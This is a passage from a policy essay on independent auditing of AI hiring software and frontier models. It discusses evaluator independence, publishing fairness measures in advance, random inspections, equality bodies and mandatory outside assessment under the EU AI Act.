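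| Federal bills | A new regulator would set up the evaluations, and who pays is disputed | Evaluators inside the company (FRONTIER, SAFE AI) | Model cards (FRONTIER, as introduced) | Yes, for the government | Not a stated aim |
| EU external evaluators | The developer, while the AI Office scores evaluators | As much as the evaluation needs | Summaries in some cases | The AI Office can restrict or recall a model | Only if the developer identifies a systemic risk |
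| UK roadmap | The client | Whatever the client allows | The client decides | None | If the client asks for it |

### Why fairness is mostly missing

Even critics of self-regulation have focused on catastrophe. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent Senate leaders a letter asking for mandatory independent audits and government-set standards, citing "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI, 2026). Consumer Reports, Common Cause and many others also signed it. The letter mentions child safety and whistleblowers, but not discrimination.

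One reason for this is that the reviews grew out of tests for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats outside assessment as a complement to companies' internal work, and says that the right mix depends partly on how close a model is to a capability threshold. A developer can define such a threshold for helping to make a pathogen, but bias has no point at which it suddenly becomes dangerous. A general-purpose model's uses are also hard to predict, and people disagree about which risks matter most, as CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out. (CDT is the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group.)

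The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the main ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. All three could happen under the White House accord.

The outside auditor checks whether the developer's controls work, and may therefore miss a risk for which the developer has none. For example, an auditor who examines only controls against hacking would miss the hiring bias that Karvonen and Marks found. The accord also concentrates on rare disasters, although far more people apply for jobs through AI software each year than experience such disasters. Finally, a developer can choose a friendly auditor and a narrow scope, then show the favourable report to customers and judges. In CDT's *Assessing AI* (2025), by contrast, impartial reviewers decide what to examine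 and how to describe their findings.

CDT has also warned of "regulatory moats", where only large companies can afford the required reviews. The accord's signatories are all large, so this is less of a problem for them than for a start-up that sells CV software.

Fairness tests could be added to reviews that already cover cyberattacks and weapons. An evaluator already working inside a frontier company with access to the model could run a few dozen realistic hiring prompts and compare the results for different groups. This would add little to the cost of the review, but it would require different people, since experts on pathogens rarely know much about employment discrimination. The results would describe the model and not the retailer's hiring, which depends on the retailer's cut-off and recruiters.

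### Keeping evaluators independent

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules on independence. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a set called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises its loopholes. To illustrate them, he imagines a man who helps to found an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father, who has also invested in the AI company, funds the organisation through his charity. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

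Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 doesn't reliably catch such conflicts, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. AEF-1 also lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His example is extreme, but it includes a common situation in which an evaluator needs the company's permission to test its next model and so has a reason to be lenient about the current one.

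The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an organisation that would accredit evaluators and fund them so that they no longer depend on the companies they assess. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators at random and had others repeat some of their tests, it would resemble the scheme that worked on Gujarat's pollution auditors. Accreditation alone would do less, because accredited evaluators could still want companies to hire them again. It would at least help buyers in a field that the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

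### Publishing the fairness measure

The easiest reform aimed at fairness itself would be to make developers and employers publish how they judged whether a system was fair. The retailer could state on a single page which fairness measure it chose and why, which groups it compared, the cut-off it used, the largest gap it was willing to accept, and the results. A trade union could then see that the software met equalised odds while selecting group B at about half the rate of group A. At present, the union would probably learn this only through a leak or a lawsuit.

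Publication also helps people interpret an audit. *Independent evaluations*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), argues that disclosing an audit's scope and method is especially important when auditors have no common standard. Without that disclosure, readers can't tell whether two tools that "passed" their audits met the same test.

Writing the page would cost very little, but, as in New York, the risk of lawsuits would give employers a reason to publish nothing. Lawmakers could require every large employer to file a statement, even if only to declare that it uses no software to rank applicants. Anyone could then see which employers had broken the law by not filing, and making a false declaration would be much riskier than not publishing a page.

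The page would contain no source code or training data, so trade secrecy is a weak objection. A better objection is that developers would optimise whatever number they had to publish and let other problems grow. That risk is a reason to publish results for several measures.

### Choosing the measure before the test

Publication alone would not stop a company from testing its tool on many fairness measures and reporting only one that it passed. If an unfair tool had a 30% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests, it would have an 83% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). Real fairness measures overlap, so the chance would be lower, but the company would still have an advantage. Choosing the measure before testing, as the draft European standard on bias would require, removes that advantage.

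Medicine's long experience with this rule shows that somebody has to enforce it. Before a clinical trial begins, researchers register the outcomes they will measure. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. In 58, the published results left out planned outcomes or added new ones without explanation, even though the journals had expert reviewers and anyone could look up the plans.

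A developer could also test its software privately, see which measure it passes, and only then register that measure. An auditor could guard against this by running the registered test on people who applied after the registration date, whose data the developer could not have seen. The retailer would have to wait several months for enough applications, but it could use that time for a limited trial in which recruiters still read every CV.

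### Involving the people affected

Neither of these reforms would improve a bad definition of "qualified". The people the software ranks might notice that rewarding punctuality penalises those with long bus journeys, or that a career break is a poor measure of a shop assistant's ability. *Missing Links in AI Governance*, published by the Canadian research institute Mila and quoted by Duo, argues that the communities most likely to be harmed need better representation in audits.

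When advocates asked why New York's audit law didn't cover disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure, according to a speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). This is partly true statistically. Disabilities differ so much that a single selection rate for all disabled applicants is not very informative, and the retailer might receive only three applications a year from blind people. But a blind applicant could quickly discover that the online test doesn't work with a screen reader. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* makes a similar point, that the same product can need a completely different evaluation when its users have disabilities.

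Researchers have begun to develop systematic methods for outside review. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method that covers each stage of a system's life and the people involved, and examines the process as well as the results. The researchers tried it on a public agency's tool for allocating housing and interviewed the people concerned. Hasan, Brown and colleagues, who have done such work for clients, found in *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* that a technical bias test depends on a broader assessment of the setting and the ethical risks, because the test alone can't show which groups to worry about.

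A panel of twenty people would cost little compared with developing the software. Finding the right twenty is harder, because applicants have no organisation of their own and those who volunteer may not be typical. Members could also disagree, for instance about whether to favour local people who have been unemployed for a long time.

The more serious danger is that a company consults people and then ignores them. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients opposed Smart Check from early on, but the city went ahead with its trial. A panel would have more influence if the company had to publish and respond to the panel's advice, or if the panel chose some of the groups and situations that the auditor tested.

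### Inspecting at random

Random inspection would show how common serious faults are, which complaints and press investigations cannot. If an authority inspected 100 hiring systems chosen at random and found serious faults in 20, it could estimate that between about 13% and 29% of all such systems had them. It could repeat the inspections two years later to see whether the law was working.

Random visits also deter companies that nobody suspects. Suppose a developer can save €100,000 a year by skipping proper bias tests, and an inspector would certainly notice and fine it €1 million. Skipping the tests is then profitable if the yearly chance of a visit is below 10%. With a €5 million fine, which is well within the AI Act's maximum, that threshold falls to 2%. Real inspectors miss some violations, so visits would have to be somewhat more frequent than these figures suggest.

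Random inspections would take up a lot of an authority's time. For France's CNIL, 100 inspections of hiring software would equal almost a third of all the inspections it carried out in 2024. An official could fairly object that random selection wastes visits on careful companies when many others have drawn complaints. An authority could sensibly reserve perhaps a fifth of its inspections for random selection and use the rest where there are grounds for suspicion. Inspectors would also need something definite to check, which is another reason to make companies record in advance how they measure fairness and how large a disparity they will tolerate.

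### Review by equality bodies

An inspector can confirm that the retailer kept its promise, but someone must also be able to tell the retailer that the promise was inadequate. Equality bodies are well placed to do this because they already decide whether an employer has a good enough reason for treating groups differently. The Dutch and French bodies did so in the Facebook cases without the access to documents that the AI Act will give them.

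Equality bodies may also get more resources. Two EU directives from 2024 gave member states until June 2026 to ensure that these bodies had enough staff and money, and the power to investigate discrimination and take part in court cases. Hiring a few statisticians would probably be the most useful step. Without them, an equality body would have to trust the developer's account of why it could not have built a less harmful tool. Equality bodies would also need to work with the data protection authority, because equality law doesn't cover unfairness that affects everyone equally.

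Some people will object that outside review would impose one official view of fairness on every employer. Recent US policy shows why this concern is serious. Federal agencies are abandoning disparate impact, and an executive order of July 2025 required them to buy only language models that don't favour what it called ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. If a federal regulator also judged the fairness of private hiring tools, its verdicts on the same tools could reverse after an election.

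An equality body can reduce this danger by ruling out bad justifications instead of prescribing a single measure. It could require the retailer to explain any selection-rate ratio below 0.8 and reject the explanation if the retailer had never checked whether punctuality matters for the job. Two employers could still lawfully choose different measures. Employers could also appeal the body's decisions in court, which would gradually produce the case law on fairness that Europe lacks. Without an official view, an unelected developer often decides what counts as fair, using a standard few people can see.

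### Requiring outside assessment for some uses

The most demanding proposal is to forbid the sale of certain systems until an outsider has assessed them. The European Commission could require this for hiring software under Article 43(6) of the AI Act. Unlike inspections and rulings, this assessment would find faults before the software had rejected any applicants.

There may be too few assessors. If 1,000 systems each needed an assessment that took 40 working days, the work would occupy about 200 people full time for a year. Europe could train that many good assessors within a few years, but not before December 2027. The think tank interface has proposed public funding for assessors of general-purpose models and more government capacity to do evaluations, and the same approach could work here. Authorities could start with the products that the most employers use, because each assessment would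 then protect the most applicants.

False reassurance may be harder to avoid. A retailer that sees a certificate is likely to stop asking questions, even if the assessor tested the software on office workers and the retailer is hiring drivers. Making assessors liable for wrong certificates would encourage care, but it could also make them timid. One commenter on NTIA's work thought that auditors facing liability should keep as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions. An assessor can give a yes-or-no answer on whether selection rates are correct, but not on whether the software is fair. Liable assessors would therefore tend to certify only the arithmetic, and the certificate would have to make that clear.

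Fees would also burden small developers more than large ones. A €50,000 assessment would take 10% of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns €500,000, but 0.1% for a company that earns €50 million. Governments could instead charge every developer in the market a small percentage of its sales and pay the assessors from the proceeds. Small developers could then afford to take part, and assessors would no longer depend on fees from the companies they assess.
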